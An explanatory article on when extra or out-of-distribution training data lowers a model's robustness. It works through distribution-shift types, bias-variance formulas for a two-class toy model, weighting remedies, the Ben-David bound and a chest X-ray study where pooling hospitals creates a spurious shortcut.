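# When extra training data makes a model less robust, and how to select the data that helps

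## What it means for extra data to hurt robustness

A machine-learning model such as an image classifier learns from labelled examples how to label new inputs. Its developers usually test it on held-out examples from the same source as the training data, then use it under different conditions, such as in another season or country, or with another camera. Robustness is how well the model maintains its performance under such a change. Training on more data is the standard advice for improving robustness, and it often works, but extra data from the wrong source can leave a model no more robust and sometimes makes it worse at the task the data was collected for. Whether a dataset "hurts" also depends on what it is compared with and how the result is scored, and papers differ on both.

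### Targets, auxiliary data and shifts

Suppose a system that reads road signs from a car's camera will work mostly at night. The *target distribution* is the distribution of inputs and labels on which the model should perform well, here night-time photographs of signs with their correct names. *Auxiliary data* is training data from any source other than the target distribution's own training set. A developer might collect it (daytime photographs, say), generate it with another model, or make it by *augmentation*, which adds altered copies of training examples, such as noisy, rotated or recoloured images. Labels assigned by a model rather than a person are *pseudo-labels*. Data from a distribution that differs from the target is *out-of-distribution*, or OOD. Many papers also use OOD for test data that differs from the training data, so it helps to check which distribution a paper uses as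 its reference.

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model trained on and the data on which people test or use it. If x is the input and y is the label, a covariate shift changes P(x) but not the correct label for any given input. For example, the photographs may get darker, but a stop sign is still a stop sign. In a label shift, the label frequencies P(y) change, as when a car leaves the city for the motorway and passes far fewer stop signs. In a concept shift, P(y|x) changes, as when the same sign means something else across a border. Some papers classify shifts differently. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) distinguishes a change in label frequencies from a change in P(x|y), which describes what inputs with a given label look like.

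The difference between covariate and concept shift matters a good deal for auxiliary data. Daytime photographs are an example of covariate shift if their labels are correct but their inputs come from the wrong region. Under concept shift, the labels are wrong for the target, as with photographs from a country with different traffic rules, and adding more of these photographs won't fix that.

Robustness is always relative to a specific shift or attack (a deliberate change to the input, within some size limit, that makes the model err). A model can perform well under one and fail under another. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) tested driving models in a simulator and changed one condition at a time. Moving from rural to urban scenes or from day to night lowered performance by about 31% each, swapping the other road users by about 10%, and moderate rain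 by about 7%. A single "robustness score" for such a model would mostly reflect which of these tests it included.

### Three baselines for the same dataset

Suppose the sign-reading team has 1,000 labelled night images and someone offers it 10,000 auxiliary images. Of these, 2,000 show signs at dusk and 8,000 show signs at noon. The team trains four models and tests each on new night images. The accuracies below are invented.

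| Training set | Accuracy at night |
|---|---|
| 1,000 night images | 80% |
| 1,000 night images + all 10,000 auxiliary images | 84% |
| 1,000 night images + 10,000 further night images | 93% |
| 1,000 night images + the 2,000 dusk images | 88% |

The auxiliary set helps by 4 points compared with no extra data, but it does 9 points worse than the same number of target examples. It also does 4 points worse than its own best subset, because the dusk images alone would have brought the model to 88% and adding the noon images lowers that. All three comparisons are fair, but they answer different questions. The no-extra-data baseline suits a team that must take the whole set or none of it. The equal-size baseline measures the loss from the mismatch, which is useful when the team could pay for more night photography. The best-subset baseline matters for *data selection*, which means choosing a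 subset of the candidate data, or weights on it, before or during training. A dataset that loses to no extra data must also lose to its best subset, since taking nothing is one of the options. But a dataset can lose to its best subset and still beat no extra data, and "this data is harmful" often means only that a better subset existed.

Real experiments show the same dependence on the baseline. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, trained CLIP, a model that learns from images paired with captions, on 57 million natural photographs from the web. It reached 17.81% accuracy on drawings, paintings and other renditions. When they swapped 13 million of the photographs for renditions, keeping the total fixed, accuracy rose to 40.78%. The same swap lowered accuracy on natural photographs by less than a point (39.72% to 38.97%), while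 *adding* renditions to a fixed set of photographs raised it slightly. So whether renditions seem mildly harmful or mildly helpful to photograph recognition depends on the baseline, though the effect is small enough that the drop from the swap disappears on versions of the test sets that the team had not cleaned.

The best-subset baseline is impractical because ten thousand candidate images have 2^10,000 subsets, far too many to train on. Studies of selection therefore usually compare the subset their method picks with a random subset of the same size. The result of this comparison also depends on the test data. *Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?* (2026) tested ten sampling policies for models that predict the forces between atoms. Stratifying the data by chemical formula did slightly worse than random sampling on test data similar to the training data, but markedly better on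 test data from a shifted distribution.

### Averages, worst groups and effective robustness

Average accuracy, the share of all test examples a model gets right, can rise while the model gets worse for some of the people or situations it serves. Suppose a test set holds 900 day images and 100 night images, and a model scores 90% on the day images and 70% on the night images. Its average accuracy is (810 + 70) / 1,000, or 88%. After training on a large batch of extra daytime images, it scores 95% on the day images and 60% on the night images. Its average accuracy rises to 91.5%, but its *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy over a fixed set of subgroups of the test data, falls from 70% to 60%.

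A common cause of such gaps is a *spurious correlation*, a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but not where the model is used. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists image textures, backgrounds and clinical heuristics in medical data among the spurious features that models exploit. Training against such cues can shift errors to other inputs. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), two vision-language models were trained on growing numbers of examples with misleading cues. They improved on kinds of misleading cues that were absent from their training data, but got worse on images with no misleading cue. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in models of physical systems, where changing the training mixture redistributed errors across a grid of test conditions rather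 than lowering them everywhere.

The third measure corrects for the fact that better models tend to be better everywhere. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of a model A with 80% accuracy on the standard test and 75% on a shifted one, and a model B with 90% and 76%. B is more accurate under the shift. It also loses 14 points to the shift where A loses 5, and they would call A the more robust of the two. To make this precise they plot many ordinary models, fit a curve β that predicts shifted accuracy from standard accuracy, and define *effective robustness* as whatever a model achieves beyond the prediction:

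$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ accuracy under shift. If ordinary models with 80% on the standard test typically get 68% on the shifted one, and those with 90% get 80% (numbers invented for the illustration), then A has an effective robustness of +7 points and B of −4.

Suppose extra data turned A into B. Accuracy under shift went up by a point and effective robustness went down by 11. For someone who only cares about the shifted conditions, B is still the better model, and it would be odd to refuse the data. Effective robustness is useful for judging whether an intervention helped with the shift in particular. A bad model can also score well on it. Taori and colleagues found that *adversarial training*, which trains on inputs perturbed within a size limit to make the model err, gave an average of 6.7 points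 of effective robustness to small changes between video frames. Yet for the standard ResNet-50 architecture, accuracy on those frames was on average 8.5 points lower than without adversarial training. They therefore also ask for a gain in plain accuracy under shift, which they call relative robustness.

### Why "collect more data" became the default

The advice to add more data is well supported. More examples from the same distribution make a model's estimates more stable. Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026), in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, recount that in 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues observed predictable gains from additional data across language, vision and speech. For language models, Rodchenko, Noy and Scherrer (2025), in *Not Every AI Problem is a Data Problem*, trace the habit of adding data to two "scaling laws". OpenAI researchers related performance to computing budget,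 model size and dataset size in 2020, and Google DeepMind researchers concluded in 2022 that model and dataset should grow in equal proportion. Rodchenko and colleagues point out that most such laws assume an unlimited supply of good data.

None of this concerns distribution shift directly, but a 2021 finding known as "accuracy on the line" provided a connection. Across many models and datasets, higher accuracy on the ordinary test goes with higher accuracy under shift. If that always held, anything that improved ordinary test accuracy would also improve accuracy under shift, and more data would very likely help.

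Taori and colleagues had by then tested 204 models in 213 conditions, all built around ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. Many of the models used techniques designed for robustness, such as augmentation and adversarial training. These techniques often helped on synthetic shifts, such as added blur, noise or simulated fog, but helped little or not at all on natural shifts, where the test images are unmodified photographs collected in a different way. Robustness to synthetic corruptions was only weakly correlated (0.24) with robustness on a fresh re-collection of the ImageNet test set.

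Much larger training sets were the main exception, and the gain was small. In the best case on the re-collected test set, a model trained with 300 million extra images cut the accuracy drop from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Another model trained with the same 300 million images had no effective robustness (−0.23 points). Shrinking ImageNet by factors of 2 to 32 lowered accuracy but did not change effective robustness, so any benefit from the larger datasets probably came from something other than their size.

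Later work suggests that robustness depends on how much of the range of possible images the training data covers. Friedman and Chowers, in *Control+Shift* (2024), used an image generator to produce training sets that covered a chosen part of its range, and tested on other parts. Doubling the number of images from the same part did not improve robustness. Training on images from the whole range eliminated the drop in accuracy, but the test images were then no longer from a new part of the range. Web-scale models may benefit from a similar overlap. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, observe that web datasets already contain the blur and compression artefacts used in older robustness tests, so high scores on those tests may just reflect training on similar images. They built six artificial distortions that are rare on the web. Most models scored much lower on these, but the best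 matched or beat the best human observers, so contamination cannot fully explain their robustness. Gains can also be smaller on real-world data. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025), starting a small network from ImageNet-trained weights raised its accuracy from 62% to 82% on datasets with controlled shifts, but only from 54% to 62% on real-world ones.

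More data can also make a model less robust. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) studies a linear classifier in a setting where a few signal features determine the label and the shift moves only the irrelevant "nuisance" features. If some training labels are wrong, a classifier can fit every example only by putting weight on nuisance features. These weights do little harm on ordinary test data, but the errors add up when a shift pushes against many of them at once. A larger dataset with the same rate of wrong labels contains more of them, so in the paper's simulations accuracy under shift fell as the dataset grew, even though ordinary accuracy kept rising. The researchers also trained more than 400 models on satellite images with a built-in spurious correlation. Among the models that had fitted wrong labels perfectly, higher ordinary accuracy went with lower accuracy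 under shift. Among those trained on clean labels, or that had not fully fitted the noisy ones, the two accuracies still rose together. Further tests suggested that the inverse relation also required the spurious correlation.

Rubachev and colleagues report the most recent large check, from October 2026, on eight prediction tasks with tabular data (flight delays, cooking times, weather and so on). They grew the training sets from 10,000 to as many as ten million rows, and in most tasks tested on a later period. More data usually helped on both ordinary and shifted tests. Past roughly a million rows, however, neural networks whose settings the team had tuned on data from the training period kept improving on ordinary tests but got worse on the later period in several tasks. When the team tuned on data that resembled the shifted test, performance there generally held steady or improved. The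 study covers only eight tasks, but it suggests that collecting more data is still decent advice for people who have some validation data from the target, and riskier for those who don't.

### Four proposed mechanisms

Researchers have proposed four explanations for the harm, and more than one can apply to a single case. In *distribution mismatch*, the auxiliary examples bias the model toward a rule that suits their source, and this bias eventually outweighs the benefit of having more examples. In *spurious correlation*, the extra data creates or strengthens a link that doesn't hold when the model is used. For example, a model may learn to recognize which hospital took an X-ray and use that to predict disease. *Wrong labels*, whether from careless annotators, pseudo-labelling or a real difference in what the label means, teach the model errors that more data of the same kind won't correct.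 With *limited model capacity*, a model too small to fit both the target and the auxiliary data loses accuracy on one as it gains accuracy on the other, even if every label is correct.

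## A two-class example in which outside data first helps and then hurts

*The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data* (De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) studies distribution mismatch in a classifier simple enough to solve by hand, with a single input and two equally common classes. In the target distribution, inputs from class 0 follow a bell curve (a Gaussian) centred at −µ, and inputs from class 1 follow one centred at µ. Both curves have variance σ². The outside data, meaning auxiliary data from a shifted distribution, is the same except that both curves sit Δ further to the right. For example, the input could be a blood test that reads higher in sick patients than in healthy ones, and the outside data could be records from a second laboratory whose instrument reads Δ too high.

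The classifier trains on a pool of n target examples and m outside examples, with no record of which are which. It computes the mean of each class, sets its threshold midway between the two means, and assigns anything above the threshold to class 1. The best threshold is 0 for the target data but Δ for the outside data, so the correct label for a reading between 0 and Δ depends on which laboratory it came from. The example therefore involves concept shift as well as a change in the inputs.

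### Bias, variance and the turning point

Outside examples make up a share m/(n+m) of each class. On average, they shift both class means to the right by that share of Δ, and the midpoint moves with them. The threshold therefore has a bias of mΔ/(n+m).

Outside examples also make the threshold more stable. Each class mean averages (n+m)/2 independent readings, so its variance is 2σ²/(n+m). The threshold is half the sum of two such means, which gives it a variance of ¼ × 4σ²/(n+m), or σ²/(n+m). Its mean squared error, the average squared distance from the correct value of 0, is the squared bias plus the variance:

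$$\mathrm{MSE}(m) = \left(\frac{m\Delta}{n+m}\right)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n+m}$$

One of the paper's settings has n = 100, µ = 5, σ = 10 and Δ = 1.6, which gives the following values.

| Outside examples (m) | Squared bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 24 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 1.14 | 0.33 | 1.47 |
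| 1,000 | 2.12 | 0.09 | 2.21 |
| no limit | 2.56 | 0.00 | 2.56 |

The first few outside examples reduce the error because they lower the variance immediately and add only a small bias, which becomes even smaller when squared. The error is lowest near m = 24 and returns to its starting value near m = 64. Between those two points, the outside data still helps, but using less of it would help more. Past 64, it makes the error larger than it would be with no outside data, and an unlimited supply would leave the threshold at 1.6, the correct value for the outside laboratory.

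All of this concerns the threshold. The effect on the share of patients the classifier gets wrong is tiny in this example, because the two classes overlap so much that even a perfect threshold misclassifies 30.85% of them. The paper's formula for the error rate gives 30.941% with no outside data, 30.933% at the best point and 31.08% in the limit. So the example is good evidence that the curve can turn, and no guide to how much is at stake. (The paper's figure marks m = 28 as the best point, while its formula bottoms out near 24. The curve is so flat there that the two error rates differ by about a ten-thousandth of a percentage point.)

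### How large a mismatch does net harm

Setting the derivative of the mean squared error to zero gives the turning point, and setting the error equal to σ²/n, its value with no outside data, gives the break-even point. Both are simplest as shares of the pool. The error is lowest when outside data makes up σ²/(2nΔ²) of the pool, and it returns to its starting value at exactly twice that share. In the example these shares are 19.5% and 39%. A share can't exceed 100%, so three cases follow:

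- If Δ² is at most σ²/(2n), more outside data always helps.
- If Δ² lies between σ²/(2n) and σ²/n, outside data stops helping at some point, but no amount of it is worse than none.
- If Δ² exceeds σ²/n, enough outside data does net harm.

The threshold's standard error, its typical error when the classifier trains on target data alone, is σ/√n. Outside data can do net harm only if the shift is larger than that. With σ = 10, this critical shift falls from 1 with 100 target examples to 0.5 with 400 and 0.1 with 10,000.

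The possible benefit also shrinks as the target sample grows. With 10,000 target examples and the same shift of 1.6, the best number of outside examples is about 20, which lowers the mean squared error by only 0.1%. An unlimited supply would raise the error 256-fold. The pattern can still appear with a large target sample if the problem is noisy enough. De Silva and colleagues show the error falling and then rising with 500 target examples after increasing σ to 16, where the critical shift is about 0.72.

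An error curve that only falls may also just end too early to show the rise. For Δ = 0.8, the paper's plot shows the error falling until the plot ends at 200 outside examples, but the formula gives a turning point of about 357.

### The same curve in neural networks

Neural networks have no single threshold to solve for, so De Silva and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on a few target images, whose number stayed fixed, and an increasing number of outside images. They tested the networks only on target images and averaged the results of most experiments over ten runs.

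Some of the outside images were distorted versions of the target classes. In one test, the network had to tell birds from cats using 100 target images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, and the outside images were birds and cats rotated by a fixed angle. Adding more images kept reducing error when the rotation was slight, but at 60° and 135° error first fell and then rose. With 50 outside images rotated by 135° for every target image, one of the two networks had a higher error than it did with no outside images. Similarly, adding lightly blurred frogs and horses helped throughout, while heavily blurred ones helped only in small numbers. With handwritten digits, error also fell and then rose for larger rotations.

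Other tests used images from a different source. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the task was to recognize dogs, elephants and horses in photographs from 30 target examples. Adding sketches first lowered the error and then raised it. The error followed a similar curve on DomainNet, a larger collection of the same type, when the task was to tell birds from planes. In a harder version with 40 kinds of animal, the error fell and then rose for two of the three outside styles.

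These effects span several percentage points rather than hundredths of one, but many of the classifiers are poor. In the conference slides of De Silva and colleagues, the error on PACS photographs with sketches added is roughly 56% to 62%, while guessing among three animals would give 67%. The 40-animal classifier was wrong 85% of the time. One would expect outside data to help at first when the target set is very small, and in the team's tests the dip in error faded or vanished as the target set grew.

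Mismatched outside data doesn't always start to hurt as more is added. When the target was CIFAR-10 and the outside images came from ImageNet, shrunk to the same size and showing the same ten classes, error kept falling as the team added more, though more slowly than with extra CIFAR-10 images. The experiment can't show whether the shift is small enough that ImageNet images always help or whether error would start rising with more images than the team tested.

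The team then tried three standard remedies on a combination chosen to be bad, with birds against cats as the target and ships against trucks as the outside data. None of the remedies used information about which training images were outside data. Augmentation (random crops and flips) and pretraining on 14,000 images of birds and cats both lowered the error overall, but it still rose as the outside share grew. Tuning the training settings didn't stop the rise either, even though the team tuned on a validation set containing only target images, which someone unaware of the outside data would not have.

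### Predicting the turning point

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Data Efficient Multi-Source Transfer Learning*, derived a turning point for a much wider class of models. They measure error by the expected Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard number for how far one probability distribution is from another, between the learned distribution and the true target distribution. For a model with one parameter θ, this is approximately

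$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n+m} + \frac{m^2}{(n+m)^2}\,t\right), \qquad t = J(\theta_0)\,(\theta_1-\theta_0)^2$$

Here θ₀ and θ₁ are the true parameter values for the target and the outside source. J is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely each example pins the parameter down. The number t is thus the squared mismatch, measured against the noise in a single example. If n·t is at most 0.5, the best choice is to take every outside example. Otherwise the best number is

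$$m^* = \frac{n}{2nt-1}$$

or everything available, if that is fewer. Treating the midpoint as the only unknown in the blood-test example gives t = Δ²/σ² = 0.0256, and the formula returns 24. The match is no coincidence, since the expression in brackets is then the threshold's mean squared error divided by σ². For more complicated models the result is an approximation for large samples, and the derivation assumes that source and target differ only slightly and share the same form of model.

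With several sources, the mismatch depends on the average displacement of the mixture. If two laboratories' instruments err by the same amount in opposite directions, their errors would cancel out, so choosing sources one at a time by their measured distance from the target can miss the best combination.

Zhang and colleagues turned the formula into a training method that re-estimates the best amounts as the model learns. They tested it on DomainNet with ten labelled target images for each of 345 categories, using each of the six image styles in turn as the target. Average accuracy was 16.7% with target images alone, 54.3% with every outside image added, and 55.8% with the calculated amounts, which used about 48% fewer samples. On Office-Home, a smaller collection of everyday objects, the accuracies were 45.2%, 77.2% and 78.2%.

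Nearly all of the gain in both cases came from using outside data, and stopping at the right amount added only about a point. Choosing the wrong amount can lower accuracy by more than that. When the team calculated the amounts once instead of updating them, Office-Home accuracy ranged from 68.7% to 77.2%, depending on how thoroughly they had first fitted the target data, and the best result only matched using all the outside data. The formula is exact for a given t, but t has to be estimated from the same small target sample that the outside data was meant to supplement.

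### Giving outside examples less weight

Limiting the number of outside examples is a crude remedy, because it treats each one as either fully relevant or useless. If the developer knows which examples come from outside, they can train the classifier on all the data and give the outside examples less weight.

In the blood-test example the best weight is easy to find. The target sample alone estimates the midpoint with a squared error of σ²/n. The outside sample alone has a squared error of σ²/m + Δ², and no amount of data removes the Δ². The best combination weights each estimate in inverse proportion to its squared error, so an outside example should count for

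$$w^* = \frac{1}{1 + m\Delta^2/\sigma^2}$$

of a target example. With 1,000 outside examples each counts for about 0.04, and the mean squared error is 0.73 instead of 2.21. With this weighting, adding outside data never raises the error. The benefit has a ceiling, however. All the outside examples together are worth at most σ²/Δ² target examples, which is 39 here, even if the second laboratory sends a million records. Someone who could get 40 more readings from the right instrument should prefer those.

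Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Optimization of Source Weights and Transfer Quantities in Multi-Source Transfer Learning*, derive the same rule for general models, w* = 1/(1 + tm), under the same large-sample and small-shift assumptions. They conclude that using every outside example is optimal once the weights are right. A year earlier, some of the same researchers had recommended using only part of the data. The two results are compatible because the earlier formula gave full weight to every example used. In tests with ten target images per category, the weighted method beat strong alternatives by an average of 1.3% on DomainNet and 1.4% on Office-Home.

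Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, also found that optimal weighting is crucial. They fitted a scaling law that approximately predicts test error for a mixture of target and outside data, which can help choose both the weight and the amount. They report that even unrelated outside data can lower the error, and trace this to Stein's paradox, the statistical result that when one estimates three or more quantities at once, pulling all the estimates toward an arbitrary point can reduce their total error. *Beyond Real Data* (2025) similarly treats synthetic data as a constraint on the fit. It plots error against the strength of that constraint, rather than the number of synthetic examples, and finds a U-shaped curve whose lowest point closely matches the theory.

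For neural networks, De Silva and colleagues put the weight into the training loss, the quantity that training minimizes:

$$\alpha \cdot (\text{average loss on target examples}) + (1-\alpha) \cdot (\text{average loss on outside examples})$$

Because each part is an average, pooling corresponds to α = n/(n+m), and α = ½ gives a small target set far more influence than pooling does. (In the paper's calculations for the toy classifier, α weights individual examples instead, so α = ½ is the same as pooling.) Setting α = ½ produced a falling curve on PACS, and also on CIFAR-10 when combined with augmentation. Searching for the best α worked even better and removed the rise.

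Weighting works even though a large network can fit every training example, which drives both losses toward zero whatever their weights. The team suggests that the weights still matter because the losses get close to zero without reaching it. They also had to make target images 50% or 75% of each small batch of training examples, because batches drawn at random from a pool dominated by outside data contain too few of them to learn from.

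The best α on the CIFAR-10 pairs was close to 1 but never exactly 1, which the paper takes to mean that even very different outside data always brings some benefit. The theory predicts this, but the search is weak evidence for it because the team never tried α = 1.

### The Ben-David bound

The weighted loss comes from an older and more general analysis by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Their theorem makes no assumption about bell curves or about how the two distributions relate. It puts a ceiling on the target error of whatever classifier ĥ minimizes the weighted training error. Leaving out a correction for estimating the divergence from a finite sample, the ceiling is

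$$e_t(\hat h) \le e_t(h_t^*) + 4\sqrt{K\left(\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{m}+\frac{\alpha^2}{n}\right)} + (1-\alpha)(D+2\lambda)$$

where K stands for 2 log(8/δ) + 2d log(2(n+m+1)). The ceiling holds with probability at least 1 − δ, and its parts are as follows.

- e_t(h_t*) is the target error of the best classifier the method could possibly choose. No choice of training data lowers it.
- The square-root term covers the luck of the sample and corresponds to the variance. It grows with d, the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the set of available classifiers is. It is smallest when every example counts equally.
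- D is a divergence between the two sets of inputs. Take any two available classifiers and compare how often they disagree on target inputs and on outside inputs. D is twice the largest gap this can produce. It needs no labels, and one can approximate it by training a classifier to tell the two sources apart.
- λ is the lowest combined error, target plus outside, that any single classifier achieves. It is large when the two sources call for conflicting labels, which D can't detect.
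- The factor 1 − α scales the whole penalty for mismatch, which disappears if α = 1 and the outside data counts for nothing.

Minimizing the ceiling over α gives a recommended weight. Write A for ½D + λ. If n is at least d/A², the recommendation is α = 1, which means ignoring the outside data however much of it there is. With fewer target examples it is

$$\alpha^* = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{n}{n+m}\left(1+\frac{m}{\sqrt{(d/A^2)(n+m)-nm}}\right)\right\}$$

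which can also equal 1 when there is too little outside data to be worth the mismatch. In an illustration with d = 1,601 and A = 0.715, Ben-David and colleagues put the cut-off at 3,130 target examples.

They checked the general shape on Amazon reviews, training a linear classifier to tell positive from negative clothing reviews with the help of reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchenware. Error was higher when the added reviews came from more distant product types, and the best α was higher when the target set was larger. Weights that minimized an approximate version of the ceiling also gave low test error. To find these weights, they had to assume that λ was negligible, which is plausible for reviews because "excellent" and "waste of money" mean much the same for a book and a coat.

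However, the ceiling does not predict the dip and rise in error. When De Silva and colleagues computed it for their toy classifier, it was far above the true error and its curve usually had the wrong shape, though the shapes agreed somewhat better for large shifts. With 100 target examples, no outside data and 95% confidence, the ceiling is about 2.5, even though an error rate can't exceed 1.

Judging from the formulas, the shape is wrong for two reasons. First, with simple pooling, the penalty for mismatch grows in proportion to the outside share of the pool, but the actual harm grows with roughly the square of that share, so the first few outside examples do little harm. Second, λ includes errors unrelated to mismatch. In the toy example, any threshold misclassifies at least 31% of each source, so λ, which sums the two error rates, is about 0.62 even when Δ = 0 and the outside data comes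 from the target distribution itself.

The linear penalty is probably also why the theorem has a cut-off at which all outside data should be discarded. In the exact calculation, w* gets small but never reaches zero. The theorem and the exact calculation still mostly agree in practice, because outside data equivalent to at most 39 examples is hardly worth using when you already have thousands.

### What the remedy needs

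De Silva and colleagues call their weighted loss a proof of concept because the developer must know which training examples come from outside the target distribution and must have held-out target data for tuning α. Real projects often don't meet these conditions.

Records of where the data came from can satisfy the first condition when the sources are separate hospitals or websites. Without such records, the developer has to find the outside examples by inspection, and harmful shifts can be too small to see. In the blood-test example, suppose the developer suspects the second laboratory and can compare unlimited readings from it with the 100 target readings. The shift of 1.6 is only 1.6 standard errors, so a conventional significance test at the 5% level would miss it about 64% of the time, even though pooling the two sets would more than double the threshold's mean squared error.

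Every target example held out for tuning is one fewer for training. This matters most to people with very few target examples, who also have the most to gain from outside data.

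## Chest X-rays pooled from two hospitals

In the blood-test example, the second laboratory's readings did harm because they were wrong for the target. That explanation is much weaker in *When More is Less*, where Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added chest X-rays from a second hospital to a model's training data and tested the model on patients from both hospitals. The added images resembled part of the test, yet accuracy for the worst-served group of patients fell in 47 of 108 settings. The team attributes this to a spurious correlation that appears only in the pooled data.

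### The experiment

Each "hospital" is a public collection of frontal chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR (243,000 images), CheXpert (192,000), ChestX-ray8 from the US National Institutes of Health, or NIH (113,000), and the Spanish PadChest (100,000). The team trained a separate model for each of nine yes-or-no labels: pneumonia, cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), five other conditions, "any of the seven" and "no finding". Every model was a DenseNet-121, a standard image network, starting from ImageNet weights. Each hospital served as the base, with each of the other three as the addition, for a total of 4 × 3 × 9 = 108 settings. The team trained every configuration with three random seeds.

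For each setting, they divided the test images into four groups based on which of the two hospitals the image came from and whether the patient had the disease, then scored the model by its worst-group accuracy.

Adding X-rays from the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 43% of settings. When the team shrank the pooled set to the size of the base hospital's set, that share rose to 51%, so some of the benefit of pooling came from having more images.

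If pooling made no difference and only chance moved the results, about half the settings would show a fall, so neither percentage proves harm. The falls followed a pattern, which is better evidence. For most diseases, the rarer the disease was at the added hospital relative to the base hospital, the worse the result of adding that hospital. A regression based on the disease and the ratio of its rates at the two hospitals predicted changes that correlated at 0.57 with the actual ones. Adding NIH images lowered worst-group accuracy in 59% of settings, compared with 44% for PadChest, 37% for CheXpert and 33% for MIMIC.

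### How pooling creates a shortcut

The four collections differ widely in how often each disease appears. The table gives the share of images that show each of four conditions.

| Collection | Pneumonia | Cardiomegaly | Edema | Pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | 6.82% | 17.05% | 11.83% | 4.19% |
| CheXpert | 2.43% | 12.38% | 26.01% | 9.25% |
| NIH | 1.31% | 2.51% | 2.11% | 4.66% |
| PadChest | 4.84% | 9.15% | 1.23% | 0.31% |

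About 16,600 MIMIC images (6.82% of 243,000) and about 1,500 NIH images (1.31% of 113,000) are positive for pneumonia. In the pooled data, MIMIC supplies 68% of the images but 92% of the pneumonia cases, and a MIMIC image is about five times as likely as an NIH image to show pneumonia. A model that can distinguish the two hospitals' images can lower its training error by diagnosing pneumonia more readily in MIMIC images, but this doesn't help it tell sick patients from healthy ones within either hospital.

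The shortcut works for sick patients at MIMIC and healthy patients at NIH, whom Compton and colleagues call the shortcut group. It fails for healthy patients at MIMIC and sick patients at NIH, the "leftover" group. Average accuracy can hide this failure because there are so few sick patients at NIH.

### Evidence that the models use it

In 37 of the 47 settings where worst-group accuracy fell, accuracy rose in the shortcut group and fell in the leftover group. If the model had only become better at recognizing the disease, its accuracy should not have fallen in either group. The worst of the four groups also belonged to the leftover group in 44 of the 47 settings, but this is weaker evidence because the same was true in 48 of the 61 settings where pooling helped.

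The hospital is easy to identify from the images. Compton and colleagues trained a linear classifier to name the hospital from their disease models' embeddings (the vectors a model uses to represent its inputs). It was nearly perfect for every pair of hospitals, including hospitals that the disease model had never seen. A linear classifier trained on the same embeddings to detect the disease itself reached only 70–80%.

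They also trained networks to identify the hospital from a small square at the centre of the image. With an 8×8-pixel square, the networks could separate MIMIC and CheXpert from NIH and PadChest with 99.6% accuracy. They identified which of the four hospitals an image came from with 73% accuracy at that size, and 99.4% with a 128×128 square.

File formats may explain part of the 8×8 result. NIH and PadChest images come as PNG files, while the other two collections use JPEG, whose compression leaves small traces in an image. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (Dack and Dai, 2025) studied the same four collections after converting the PNG files to JPEG, cropping the images to the lungs and blacking out the top corners, where technicians' markers usually appear. Dack and Dai could still identify each image's collection with an average F1 score (a combination of precision and recall)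 of 99%. Using only thin outlines of the organs, they scored 89%. The paper suggests that differences between the patients themselves may contribute, which would make the signal hard to remove.

Some of the lost accuracy may have a simpler explanation. Adding NIH to MIMIC lowers the pneumonia rate in the training data from 6.8% to 5.1%. A model trained on the pool may therefore diagnose pneumonia less often and miss more cases at both hospitals, without using any shortcut. The pattern in the 37 settings suggests that this doesn't explain all of the loss, since fewer diagnoses would make a model more accurate on healthy MIMIC patients, who make up most of the leftover group in this example.

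An earlier experiment separates the two explanations more clearly. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) drew 10,000 patients each from NIH and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only how the cases were split between the two hospitals. They measured AUC, the probability that a model gives a random sick patient a higher score than a random healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and AUC doesn't depend on the threshold for a diagnosis. They also tested on a third source, a network of Indiana hospitals.

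| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on the two training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the pneumonia rates at the two hospitals differed, the better the model scored on data from those hospitals and the worse it scored on data from Indiana. The improvement is clear, but the decline in Indiana is less certain because the data from there contained only 39 pneumonia cases.

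In the full data, the pneumonia rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH, so ranking patients by hospital alone, without using their X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861. A model trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on the joint test, but it scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, about the same as models trained on that hospital alone (0.802 and 0.750). Pooling may also have helped in Indiana, where the joint model scored 0.815 and the single-hospital models 0.756 and 0.725, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

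### Why cardiomegaly gained and pneumonia lost

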